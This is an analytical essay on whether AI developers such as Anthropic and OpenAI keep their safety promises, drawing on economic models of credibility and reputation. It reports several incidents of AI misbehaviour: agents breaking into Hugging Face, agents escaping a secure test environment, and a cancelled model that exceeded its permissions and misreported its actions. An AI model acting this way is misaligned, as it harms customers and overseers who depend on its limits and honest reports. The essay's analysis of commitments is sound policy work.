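Many opportunists would have accepted this burden, because a chatbot that helped someone build a weapon would have been a disaster for the company, and business customers like to hear that a supplier takes security seriously. But an opportunist might have interpreted the tests differently. Anthropic chose the more burdensome interpretation, even though the tests were inconclusive and outsiders would have struggled to disprove a claim that the model was safe enough for the old standard.

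Anthropic's record on security is a little less impressive. Eight days before the release, it amended its policy so that the ASL-3 standard no longer covered theft by some of the most capable insiders. Anthropic kept the amended promise in late May, but it was easier to keep than the one in force at the start of the month.

### The Pentagon's terms

In February 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to remove either restriction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI was not yet reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

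Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon also declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to other military contractors, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Voss reports that on 28 August a federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but a second case was still pending in September.

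Losing the $200 million contract alone would not have been a severe test. Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, that Anthropic's revenue was more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The contract would have been less than 2% of that. The blacklisting was far more dangerous, because Anthropic depends on selling to large businesses and could lose many of them if they had to choose between Claude and their government work.

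The dispute did not stop Anthropic's growth. Liu reports that its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and standing up to the Pentagon may have helped it attract staff and customers. But the company could not have known in February that it would fare this well, and a purely opportunistic management would probably have looked for a compromise, such as keeping the two restrictions in name while letting the Pentagon interpret them. AI companies had already shown that such limits were negotiable. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic itself had gradually moved away from earlier bans on military work.

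This case is the hardest one here to explain as opportunism, but it is limited evidence about Anthropic's other promises. Amodei objected to the two uses on their merits, so he might have refused them even if the company had never promised anything. In the same month, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to remove its commitment to pause development.

The restrictions were also narrow, and Anthropic had trouble telling how the military used its model. According to the Future of Life Institute, reporters asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A customer can therefore use a model in ways that alarm many people without the developer breaking its promise.

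### Did OpenAI pause under its own framework?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a category called Critical for the most dangerous capabilities. In cybersecurity, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a goal. The framework requires safeguards while OpenAI is still developing such a model, whether or not it plans to release it. An internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee.

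On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown.

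A second announcement followed eleven days later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI was also delaying its largest planned run of such training until smaller experiments gave more evidence that its safeguards worked. It cited the doubts about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra had played no part.

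OpenAI paused work under its own framework, but the framework explains only part of what it did. The restrictions on Astra followed directly from the requirement for safeguards during development. The broader pause in training was also a response to the break-in, and OpenAI described its new approach as going beyond the existing framework. In Voss's simpler account, OpenAI stopped its largest run because researchers had rated Astra Critical. But OpenAI never said Astra had definitely reached the threshold; it acted on the possibility, which is more cautious than waiting for proof.

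OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. According to Liu, the company had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter, and some investors were disappointed that it was growing more slowly than Anthropic. Altman still expected to release new models soon but said the pause would affect later ones. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra by the end of September, so the immediate delay to its products was short.

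Even an opportunist would have had good reason to pause. OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, and another incident could have brought lawsuits, new laws and the loss of large customers. Securing the training environment also protected OpenAI's own computers. Liu quotes sceptics who wondered whether laboratories would start using safety as an excuse for training runs that were going badly, since outsiders can't easily tell a real safety concern from an excuse.

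OpenAI paused training again in September. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that agents had got out of a secure test environment despite the improvements made after July. The second pause makes the marketing theory less convincing, because it required OpenAI to admit that its first repairs had not been enough. It is only weak evidence of whether OpenAI acted on principle or out of self-interest, since the company had even more reason to worry about another attack.

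OpenAI's August pause contrasts oddly with its written promises. Weeks earlier, the Future of Life Institute had listed OpenAI among the companies that had weakened their pledges to pause. In mid-2026 statements, both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the option of a slowdown only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped together. OpenAI then paused some of its training alone. Evidently, the conditions in a policy don't fully predict what a company will do when it is worried about its own systems.

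### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but reports in late September said it had cancelled the launch. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two kinds of test. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), one measured whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it accurately reported its actions.

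OpenAI had planned to use GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected the model to be much better at working without human assistance. Cancelling it had a cost, especially with competitors releasing new models every few weeks. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI therefore gave up perhaps a month or two of sales of a better model while continuing to sell several recent ones.

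Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that OpenAI deserves a fair amount of credit, but that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The credit seems fair, because a less careful company might have released the model with a warning and tried to fix it later.

Still, an opportunist could easily have made the same decision, because the flaws that made GPT-6.1 Astra dangerous also made it a worse product. Customers give these models access to their files, accounts and software. Even customers with no interest in AI safety more generally would not want an agent that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did.

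The decision is also a weak test of whether OpenAI keeps promises, because it is unclear which promise would have prevented the release. In August the company had said that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but it had not published a score that a model had to reach. If GPT-6.1 Astra had done slightly better and OpenAI had released it, outsiders could not have told whether the company had kept its word. Anthropic's decision to withhold its most powerful model earlier in 2026, described in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026), raises a similar difficulty. Both decisions are much stronger evidence that a company will sometimes give up sales because it is worried about a model than that it will do so to keep a promise.

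### How far the record can be trusted

Depending on how strictly one counts, there are about four cases in which a developer kept its word at a noticeable disadvantage to itself. Even if these were independent tests of similar promises, an industry that broke such promises half the time would still keep four in a row one time in sixteen. The real evidence is weaker, since the four cases involve only two companies and two of them happened at OpenAI within eight weeks.

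Companies announce the safeguards they switch on and the models they hold back, but they rarely announce that they have broken a promise. Outsiders have to learn that from former staff, journalists or a missing document. There is public evidence that the pledge of computing power was broken only because people who knew the team talked to reporters. A similar failure at a company with more loyal or more frightened employees might never have become public. A missing public report is much easier to notice, which may be why a delay of a few weeks at Google is one of the best-known examples.

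The reported failures date from 2023 to 2025, while most of the cases in which developers kept a costly promise date from 2026. Developers may have become more reliable, but a change in their situation could alone explain the better recent record. In 2023, a developer that kept a safety promise was mainly protecting the public from systems that did not exist yet. By the summer of 2026, developers' own agents could break into other companies' computers, so keeping a safety promise often protected the developer as well.

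Companies also choose what to promise. The signatories of the September accord have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Anyone will be able to see whether the auditors are in place, and hiring them costs a large developer very little. If all the companies meet the deadline, they will have kept another promise that cost them little.

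The promises that are hardest to keep are the least likely to be tested. Observers would learn a lot about a developer if its pledge to stop work on a dangerous model came due while a rival was ahead. But the four companies that the Future of Life Institute criticised changed their pledges before that happened, so observers cannot tell whether they would have kept the original ones.

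## Does openly revising a commitment cost as much credibility as breaking it?

A company revises a promise when it openly changes the terms before they fall due, and breaches it when it fails to keep terms still in force. The four companies that weakened their pledges to pause did so by revising them. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. GovAI counted eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since the first version, so how Anthropic treats its own promises is a precedent for much of the industry.

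### The promise of 2023

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build more capable models outpaced its ability to make them safe. The company would test a model each time it had grown fourfold in effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips. The tests were meant to give warning well before a model became dangerous, with a sixfold margin. If a model triggered the tests and the next set of safeguards was not ready, Anthropic would stop training it. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

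Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This made the main promise more believable, because a company that has prepared for a loss is more likely to accept it.

In a footnote to version 1.0, Anthropic also rejected the excuse that rivals' models were dangerous anyway, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". The company allowed itself one escape clause, a condition stated in advance under which a promise lapses. It could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would first consult governments, and it would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

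Anthropic never presented the policy as permanent, and its board could approve changes after consulting the outsiders on the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the company told readers to expect mostly incremental changes, such as a new safety level or slightly different tests.

### Small breaches and early revisions

Anthropic itself disclosed several very small breaches of version 1.0 when it issued version 2.0 in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin.

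Anthropic then relaxed some of the rules it had failed to meet. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin. It had sensible reasons, since the shorter interval had pushed staff to run tests often when they could have been improving them. Still, outsiders learn less from a company's record of compliance if the company loosens a rule after failing to meet it.

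Anthropic also withdrew its 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It did so on 31 March 2025, before the commitment came due, on the grounds that capability thresholds don't fall naturally into levels. Less than eight weeks later, it released its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. By then it had described some of the capabilities that would call for ASL-4, but not the safeguards ASL-4 would require.

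The most important change before 2026 concerned competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, has a much wider escape clause than the original. If another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and thereby creates a serious risk for the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would add little to the danger. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

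Anthropic had therefore accepted a version of the excuse it rejected in 2023. Careful readers could find the clause in a footnote to a sentence about how the board approves changes, but the policy's executive summary did not mention it.

### What Anthropic withdrew in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a complete rewrite. The company describes measures it thinks the whole industry needs, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It replaced its general promise to pause with public goals, regular risk reports and some outside review.

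The goals appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic describes them as targets it will openly grade itself against, not as hard commitments. In each Risk Report, it must explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If its case for continuing relies heavily on the danger that rivals pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and the public version omits important information.

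| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Use equally strong interim measures; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights | Report the gap and explain whether the benefits justify the risk |
| If a rival goes ahead without safeguards | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards | No general promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone |
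| Preparation for a pause | Keep finances able to support one | Warn internal stakeholders that one is possible | No general preparation; some promises to delay depend on competitors |
| When changes become public | Before Anthropic implements them | Before they take effect | On or before the day they take effect |

The rewrite made the biggest difference for models that speed up AI research. Under version 2.2, a model that could produce about two years of progress in one year would have required at least enough security to stop theft by states. Version 3.0 only recommends that level of security. Anthropic instead promises ambitious security research, detailed logs of its development work, checks on its models' behaviour, and an outside review when such a model arrives.

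*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share-offering document of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic says it has met the research threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The definition had changed since version 2.2, so it is uncertain whether the old threshold would have applied on the same date. But under the old policy, Anthropic would probably have had to either meet an extremely demanding security standard or stop work, a requirement it had removed eight and a half months earlier.

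### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic kept revising the policy, and not all the later changes weakened it. In version 3.1, on 2 April, it stated that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases, which indicates its intentions but leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic. Version 3.2, on 29 April, did tighten the policy, by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

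On 26 May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for the most dangerous biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.0 had covered models that could significantly help a capable team build weapons far worse than COVID-19. The new threshold covers models that could replace one of the few hundred specialists such a team would otherwise need to build weapons with consequences at least comparable to COVID-19. A model now has to provide more expertise, but the weapon can be less destructive, so it's hard to tell whether the threshold is easier or harder to reach.

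Version 3.4, on 8 July, narrowed Anthropic's promise to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. The company now promises to show them to at least 200 employees. It said some of the information was too sensitive to share more widely in a growing company. The change weakens a check, because in version 3.0 Anthropic had relied on a large number of employees to object if the public report left out too much. But the company also promised to disclose, in general terms, when it removes material from the public version.

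Anthropic also reworded the AI research threshold in April and July, and admitted it had been hard to define. A suspicious reader could suspect that the company changed the threshold whenever a model came close to it. The November announcement is evidence against that, since a company trying to avoid the threshold would be unlikely to declare it met on the basis of future models. By then, however, meeting the threshold obliged the company to do much less than it would have under version 2.2.

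### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade others that a model had crossed a threshold, and the federal government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to provide some of the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible".

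Anthropic says it could have avoided the problem by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. That is a good argument for revising a commitment openly. A company that keeps the word "pause" in its policy but quietly makes the conditions meaningless would damage its credibility more than an open revision would if people found out, and they might not find out for years.

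Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that the company had always been able to revise its policy, and writes that it had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The second claim is accurate for version 2.2 but overstates the warning in version 1.0, which made an exception for something like a reckless rogue state and stated in a footnote that rivals' behaviour was no excuse.

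Karnofsky also argued that rigid thresholds create bad incentives. If one test result would force a company to stop work, everyone involved has a reason to hope for a different result, and the staff who design and interpret the test know what their colleagues want. A company might then put its effort into proving that a model is just below the line instead of making the model safer. Version 3.0 reduces this pressure because less depends on the test result, but this also means the result restrains the company less.

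He also argues, as Anthropic does, that a pause by one company would not lower the overall risk, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument is weaker if the leading company is the one that pauses. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so a pause by the leader should slow its rivals somewhat too.

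Anthropic's later conduct suggests that it sees some value in slowing down alone. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company then delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. No incident had forced the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable ones.

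These steps are much smaller than an open-ended pause, which Amodei still considers infeasible and undesirable. But they show that a developer can withdraw a promise and still do part of what it had promised. Outsiders who believed the 2023 promise could have planned around it, whereas they learned of the six-week delay after the company had decided on it.

### What people had relied on

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, and Zvi Mowshowitz were among the critics of version 3.0. They objected that Anthropic staff had described the policy as binding and that people had relied on those descriptions. For example, someone might have taken a job at the company or defended it to a sceptical legislator because of the pause promise, and could not undo that when the policy changed in February 2026.

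The written record partly supports the critics. In version 1.0, Anthropic called its most significant immediate commitments, the security and testing requirements for ASL-3, "difficult, binding constraints". It did later put ASL-3 safeguards in place. An engineer may call a constraint binding because it affects what people do, even if it can be removed, but ordinary readers would have had little reason to draw that distinction. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

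Anthropic benefited from its reputation for keeping its word. At the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Amodei spoke in 2025 of "sticking to our commitments". In November 2026 he wrote that the company's track record validated its strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, sometimes does not, and sometimes acts because circumstances leave it no choice. Anthropic can reasonably cite its record when it recruits staff or asks for the public's trust, but it then has to accept that people will also count the promises it withdrew.

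Several critics also thought that the change might be right and still damage Anthropic's credibility. Even Kydland and Prescott's benevolent planner, who abandons plans for good reasons, is harder to believe the next time. Anthropic may have been right in 2026 that pausing alone would be unwise. If so, its mistake was making the promise in 2023, or letting people think it was firmer than it was, and some of the harm fell on those who relied on it.

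### Defaults that lenders forgive

Economists have studied a similar problem in government debt. Lenders can rarely take a government to court and seize its assets, so repayment depends on the government wanting to borrow again. Yet governments that default often get new loans fairly soon. *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (Grossman and Van Huyck, 1988) explained this by distinguishing two kinds of default.

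A government formally promises to repay a fixed amount, but both sides understand that it will pay less after a disaster such as a war or a failed harvest. If it then pays the reduced amount, the default is excusable and lenders continue to trust it. If it pays less than circumstances justify, lenders treat this as repudiation and stop lending. The theory fits the facts that governments usually default in visibly bad times and usually repay part of what they owe.

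Lenders forgive a reduced payment after a disaster because they have charged for the risk in advance. Suppose they need to get back 100 on average, and a disaster strikes one year in five. If the government pays only 50 after a disaster, it must pay 112.5 in other years, since 0.8 × 112.5 + 0.2 × 50 = 100. Now suppose the lenders don't know about the exception and ask for only 100. They will get back 90 on average and will feel cheated after the first disaster, even if the government had always intended to pay less in bad years.

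An excuse preserves trust only if people knew about it when they decided how much to rely on the promise. They must also be able to see that the bad event really happened, because otherwise a government could claim a disaster every year.

### What kind of change version 3.0 was

Version 3.0 does not fit the description of an excusable default very well. Everyone could see the change of mood in Washington, and Anthropic did not cause it, so it resembles a borrower's failed harvest. But the earlier versions had not listed such a change as a reason to drop the pause. The difficulty of meeting the higher safeguards is an even weaker excuse, because Anthropic had promised to pause in exactly that situation.

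Anthropic also did not use the escape clause in version 2.2, which applied if a rival was passing a threshold without adequate safeguards and creating a serious risk. Anthropic did not claim that this had happened. In version 3.0, it described the danger that one developer might pause while less careful ones continued, and wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise in case such a situation arose, whereas the clause would have let it lower its safeguards only in response to what a particular rival was doing.

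Version 3.0 is better described as an exchange of an old promise for a new one. Governments do something similar when they expect trouble and offer creditors new bonds before missing a payment. But creditors can refuse the offer, or at least bargain over it, while the people who had relied on Anthropic's pause promise could only decide how to respond after the board had approved the exchange.

The value of the exchange depends partly on whether Anthropic keeps the new promises, and its early record is good. By April 2026 it had met two of its roadmap goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met a harder goal on 6 October, almost three months early, though Anthropic graded this result itself. The goal was to be better at finding ways around its own weapons safeguards than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined, and in February the company had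 expressed only moderate confidence that it would succeed.

Anthropic also invited outside review sooner than it had to. METR examined the part of the August Risk Report on AI research before Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold that can make such a review compulsory. None of these new promises would require nearly as great a sacrifice as stopping work on a model, so keeping them cannot fully replace the trust Anthropic lost by withdrawing its commitment to pause.

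### How much trust a revision should cost

Suppose outsiders think there is a 60% chance that a developer is committed, meaning that it always performs a promise that is still in force. Such a developer never commits a breach, so a proven breach would reduce their belief to zero. But even a committed developer may openly revise a promise that it has come to think was a mistake. Say it would do so 20% of the time, while an opportunist in the same position would do so 60% of the time. After a revision, outsiders should put the chance that the developer is committed at

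0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 33%.

The timing of the revision affects these numbers. An opportunist will usually keep a promise until doing so starts to hurt its interests, because until then the promise is easy to keep and still earns trust. If an opportunist is therefore only half as likely to revise early, at 30%, the belief falls from 60% to 50% instead of 33%.

It is unclear whether Version 3.0 came early or late. Anthropic issued it more than eight months before declaring that it had met the AI research threshold. But on 10 February, two weeks before issuing it, Anthropic had said that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a lower research threshold. That threshold required little. The company already had the security in place, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model although it did not think the model had crossed the threshold.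 Anthropic was probably not trying to escape that obligation, but it could see that much more demanding ones were coming.

The Barro–Gordon model shows how much a developer can gain from a revision. A policymaker who announced higher inflation before anyone had acted would gain nothing, because everyone would adjust. After an AI developer revises its policy, some people can adjust and others cannot. Let φ be the share who cannot. If the developer had promised full safeguards and now announces a shortfall of π, the average surprise is φπ, so its cost is

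(a/2)π² − bφπ.

This is lowest when π = φb/a, and the developer then gains φ² · b²/2a compared with keeping the original promise. A breach would have gained it b²/2a. If half of the people who relied on the promise can no longer change course (φ = 1/2), a revision gains the developer a quarter of what a breach would. If none of them can change course (φ = 1), a revision gains the developer as much as a breach would.

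Outsiders also have a reason to punish revisions less severely than breaches. Suppose a developer would gain 100 from breaking a promise and 25 from revising it. Outsiders discover half of all breaches, and the developer loses 300 in trust for each one they discover. A breach then leaves it 50 worse off on average. If developers lost less than 25 in trust for a revision, they would revise promises whenever it suited them. But if they lost more than 75, a developer that could no longer keep a promise would do better to break it secretly than to revise it. A developer should therefore lose between 25 and 75 in trust for a revision, much less than the 300 it would lose for a discovered breach.

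### Revising a promise without losing trust

Giving notice helps because it lets more people adjust, which lowers φ. A business customer can reconsider when its contract comes up for renewal, and a recruit can decline a job that has not yet started. But notice can't restore the offer an employee turned down in 2024, and a legislature may need more than a year to pass a law it had thought unnecessary.

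Advance notice also makes it much less tempting to revise a policy for the sake of one model. Amodei defended the six-week training delay as substantial because American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a looser rule took effect only six months after it was announced, a finished model would lose most of its lead over rivals before the company could release it under that rule.

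Anthropic gave no such notice in February 2026, since version 3.0 took effect the day it came out. The company could introduce a waiting period without making its policy rigid. The wait could apply only to changes that loosen a promise, and models already in training could stay under the old rules. In a real emergency, the company could still use the 2023 procedure of consulting governments and publishing its reasons.

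Someone other than the company's managers should also have a say. At present the board only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Anthropic could give the trust a veto over any change that weakens a commitment. It already lets the trust approve outside reviewers, which is a step in this direction. The trust's members are not the people who relied on the promise, but at least they don't have to meet the next release date.

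People who relied on a promise also need to be able to find out that it has been withdrawn. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with each minor update, but in the changelog for version 3.0 it only describes the new version as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation. The document had changed so much that a line-by-line comparison would have been nearly useless, but a short list of the old promises, marking each as kept, weakened or withdrawn, would have been easy to write and far more helpful.

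The easiest improvement is to put the exceptions next to the promise. If Anthropic had written in its executive summary that it would pause unless a less careful rival was about to pass the same threshold, fewer people would have been impressed. But those who joined the company or defended it because of the promise would have known what they were relying on, and Anthropic could have used the exception later without seeming to go back on its word.

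## Who can punish a broken safety promise, and how much does it hurt?

Customers who discover that a product is worse than the company promised can buy from someone else. Economists have long thought that this threat can keep companies honest even when no court enforces their promises. But most of the people an AI catastrophe would hurt are not the developer's customers, so someone else may have to punish the developer for breaking a safety promise.

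### How customers keep a company honest

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) assumed that no court enforces a seller's promises and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. In their model, buyers can't judge a product's quality until they use it. But they tell one another everything, so a company that cheats one buyer loses every buyer in the next period.

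Even so, the threat of losing customers may not be enough to keep a company honest. Suppose a product costs $10 to make well and $6 to make badly, and competition has pushed the price of the good version down to $10. An honest company then makes no profit, so losing its customers would cost it nothing. It would do better to sell the bad version for $10, keep the extra $4 and leave the business. Buyers can work this out, so they refuse to pay $10 and nobody makes the good version.

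An honest company therefore needs a profit margin worth protecting. Suppose it sells one unit a year at price p, and the interest rate is r. Its profits from staying honest are worth (p − 10)/r today, because they continue indefinitely. If it cheats, it earns p − 6 once, which is worth (p − 6)/(1 + r). Honesty is at least as profitable if

p ≥ 10 + 4r.

At an interest rate of 10%, the price has to be at least $10.40. If buyers took five years to discover the cheating, the minimum would rise to $12.44, because the company could collect its dishonest profits for longer. Klein and Leffler credit a similar idea to Adam Smith, who noted in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than other equally skilled workers because customers trusted them with precious metals.

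High margins attract competitors. In Klein and Leffler's account, companies then compete partly by spending on advertising and other assets that would lose their value if customers left. This spending can reassure buyers because it shows the company has something to lose.

AI developers also have something to lose, but much of it is profit they haven't earned yet. OpenAI was still losing money in mid-2026, so losing customers would mainly reduce the profits it hopes to make later. If competition keeps prices close to costs, it may never make those profits, and the threat of losing customers will be weaker.

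### When strangers bear the harm

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers leave because they received a worse product. A developer that weakens its safeguards against biological weapons might give its customers a slightly better product, since its AI would refuse fewer harmless requests. The people at risk are mostly not customers, so they can't punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere.

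Suppose breaking a promise saves a developer $200 million and adds one chance in a thousand of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. If customers would bear 2% of the damage, their expected loss is $20 million. Self-interested customers would have little reason to impose a penalty near $200 million, so the developer would break the promise even though the expected harm was five times its gain.

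Other safety promises do protect customers. An agent that exceeds its permissions could delete a customer's files, so Klein and Leffler's mechanism gives developers a good reason to prevent that. It gives them much less reason to prevent harms that customers would hardly notice.

### What share prices show about reputation

Economists have tested this difference with event studies. They compare a company's share price in the days around bad news with the price expected from movements in the wider market. They subtract fines, compensation and other direct losses from the shortfall and attribute the rest to lost reputation, meaning investors expect the company to lose sales or face worse terms from lenders and suppliers.

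In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied the 585 companies that American authorities pursued for misrepresenting their finances between 1978 and 2002. On average, these companies lost 38% of their market value when the news came out. About a quarter of that loss corrected a share price that false accounts had inflated, and about 9% reflected expected fines and lawsuits. The remaining two thirds reflected lost reputation, and was more than 7.5 times as large as all the legal penalties. Companies that relied more on unwritten understandings with their business partners lost more, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts.

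By contrast, when companies harmed the environment, their share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties could explain, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005). The investment firm Mirova gives more detail in its summary of the same title. The economists collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and had data on fines for 148 of them. The first report of an allegation cut a company's share price by an average of 1.69%. In cases that became public before a settlement, lost reputation made up about a fifth of the loss, a share the economists could not distinguish statistically from zero.

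Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. They also found no significant loss of reputation in more recent data. Average legal penalties had risen but had fallen relative to the value of the companies paying them.

The British financial system allowed a cleaner comparison. Until 2011, its regulators usually kept an investigation secret until it ended, then announced the misconduct and the fine together. Private lawsuits rarely followed. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, started with 341 announcements and narrowed them to 40 about listed companies, with no earlier leaks or other confounding news.

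In the 26 cases that harmed customers or investors, share prices fell by an average of 2.62% over three days. In the 14 that harmed outsiders, they rose by 0.24%, which could easily have been chance. Fines do not explain the difference, since they were slightly larger for companies that had harmed outsiders. Averaged over all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the fine, or about five times the fine and compensation combined.

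| Misconduct | Cases | Average change in share price | Share of the loss due to reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accounts, United States | 585 | −38% | About two thirds |
| Wrongs against customers or investors, Britain | 26 | −2.6% | Almost nine tenths |
| Wrongs against outsiders, Britain | 14 | +0.2%, not significant | None detected |
| Environmental violations, United States | 478 | −1.7% at the first allegation | About a fifth, not significant |

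The British evidence about outsiders is weaker than it looks. Its 14 cases are too few to rule out an average fall of about 2%. Investors may also have seen most of the cases as paperwork problems, since seven involved failures to report transactions properly and four involved weak controls against money laundering. The environmental evidence is stronger because it covers many more cases and Brady and colleagues confirmed it.

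### Exceptions to the pattern

Markets sometimes punish companies for harm to outsiders. In *The Value of Names*, Kreitmeir, Lane and Raschky studied twenty years of assassinations of activists who had campaigned around mines. None of the mining companies they studied faced a legal penalty, but the median company named in reports of a killing lost more than $100 million in market value over ten days. Companies also signed 32% fewer new contracts afterwards, and gained 39% fewer new corporate customers from North America and Europe.

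The size of the loss depended on publicity. It disappeared when other major news competed for attention, and companies that operated nearby but did not appear in the reports had no significant loss.

Engelen, Enneking and colleagues (2025) studied accusations of human rights abuses more generally in *Are Firms Penalized for Their Involvement in Human Rights Violations?* and found no effect on share prices. They also considered whether heavier press coverage, clearer blame, or the involvement of campaign groups explained differences between cases. The results for assassinations probably differ because an assassination is a single, unmistakable event, while many accusations concern complicated supply chains in which several companies share the blame.

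An AI catastrophe would be at least as hard to ignore as an assassination. If people blamed one developer, that developer would probably lose many of its customers, including ones who weren't harmed. But breaking a safety promise usually raises the risk of a catastrophe without causing one. Until something goes wrong, the broken promise looks more like a bank's weak controls against money laundering, which drew no clear reaction from investors in Britain.

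OpenAI was valued at $1.4 trillion in September 2026. If a company that size broke a safety promise and investors reacted as they did to the British wrongs against customers and investors, the damage to its reputation would cut its value by about $32 billion. If they reacted as they did to the wrongs against outsiders, it might lose nothing. The $32 billion estimate is probably too high, because larger companies in the British data lost a smaller share of their value.

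A broken safety promise that harms outsiders could still alarm customers if it reveals a fault in the product they use. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was another company, but businesses using OpenAI's agents had reason to worry about their own systems. Customers would get no such warning from a secret decision to weaken a safeguard against biological weapons.

### Staff, investors and other possible punishers

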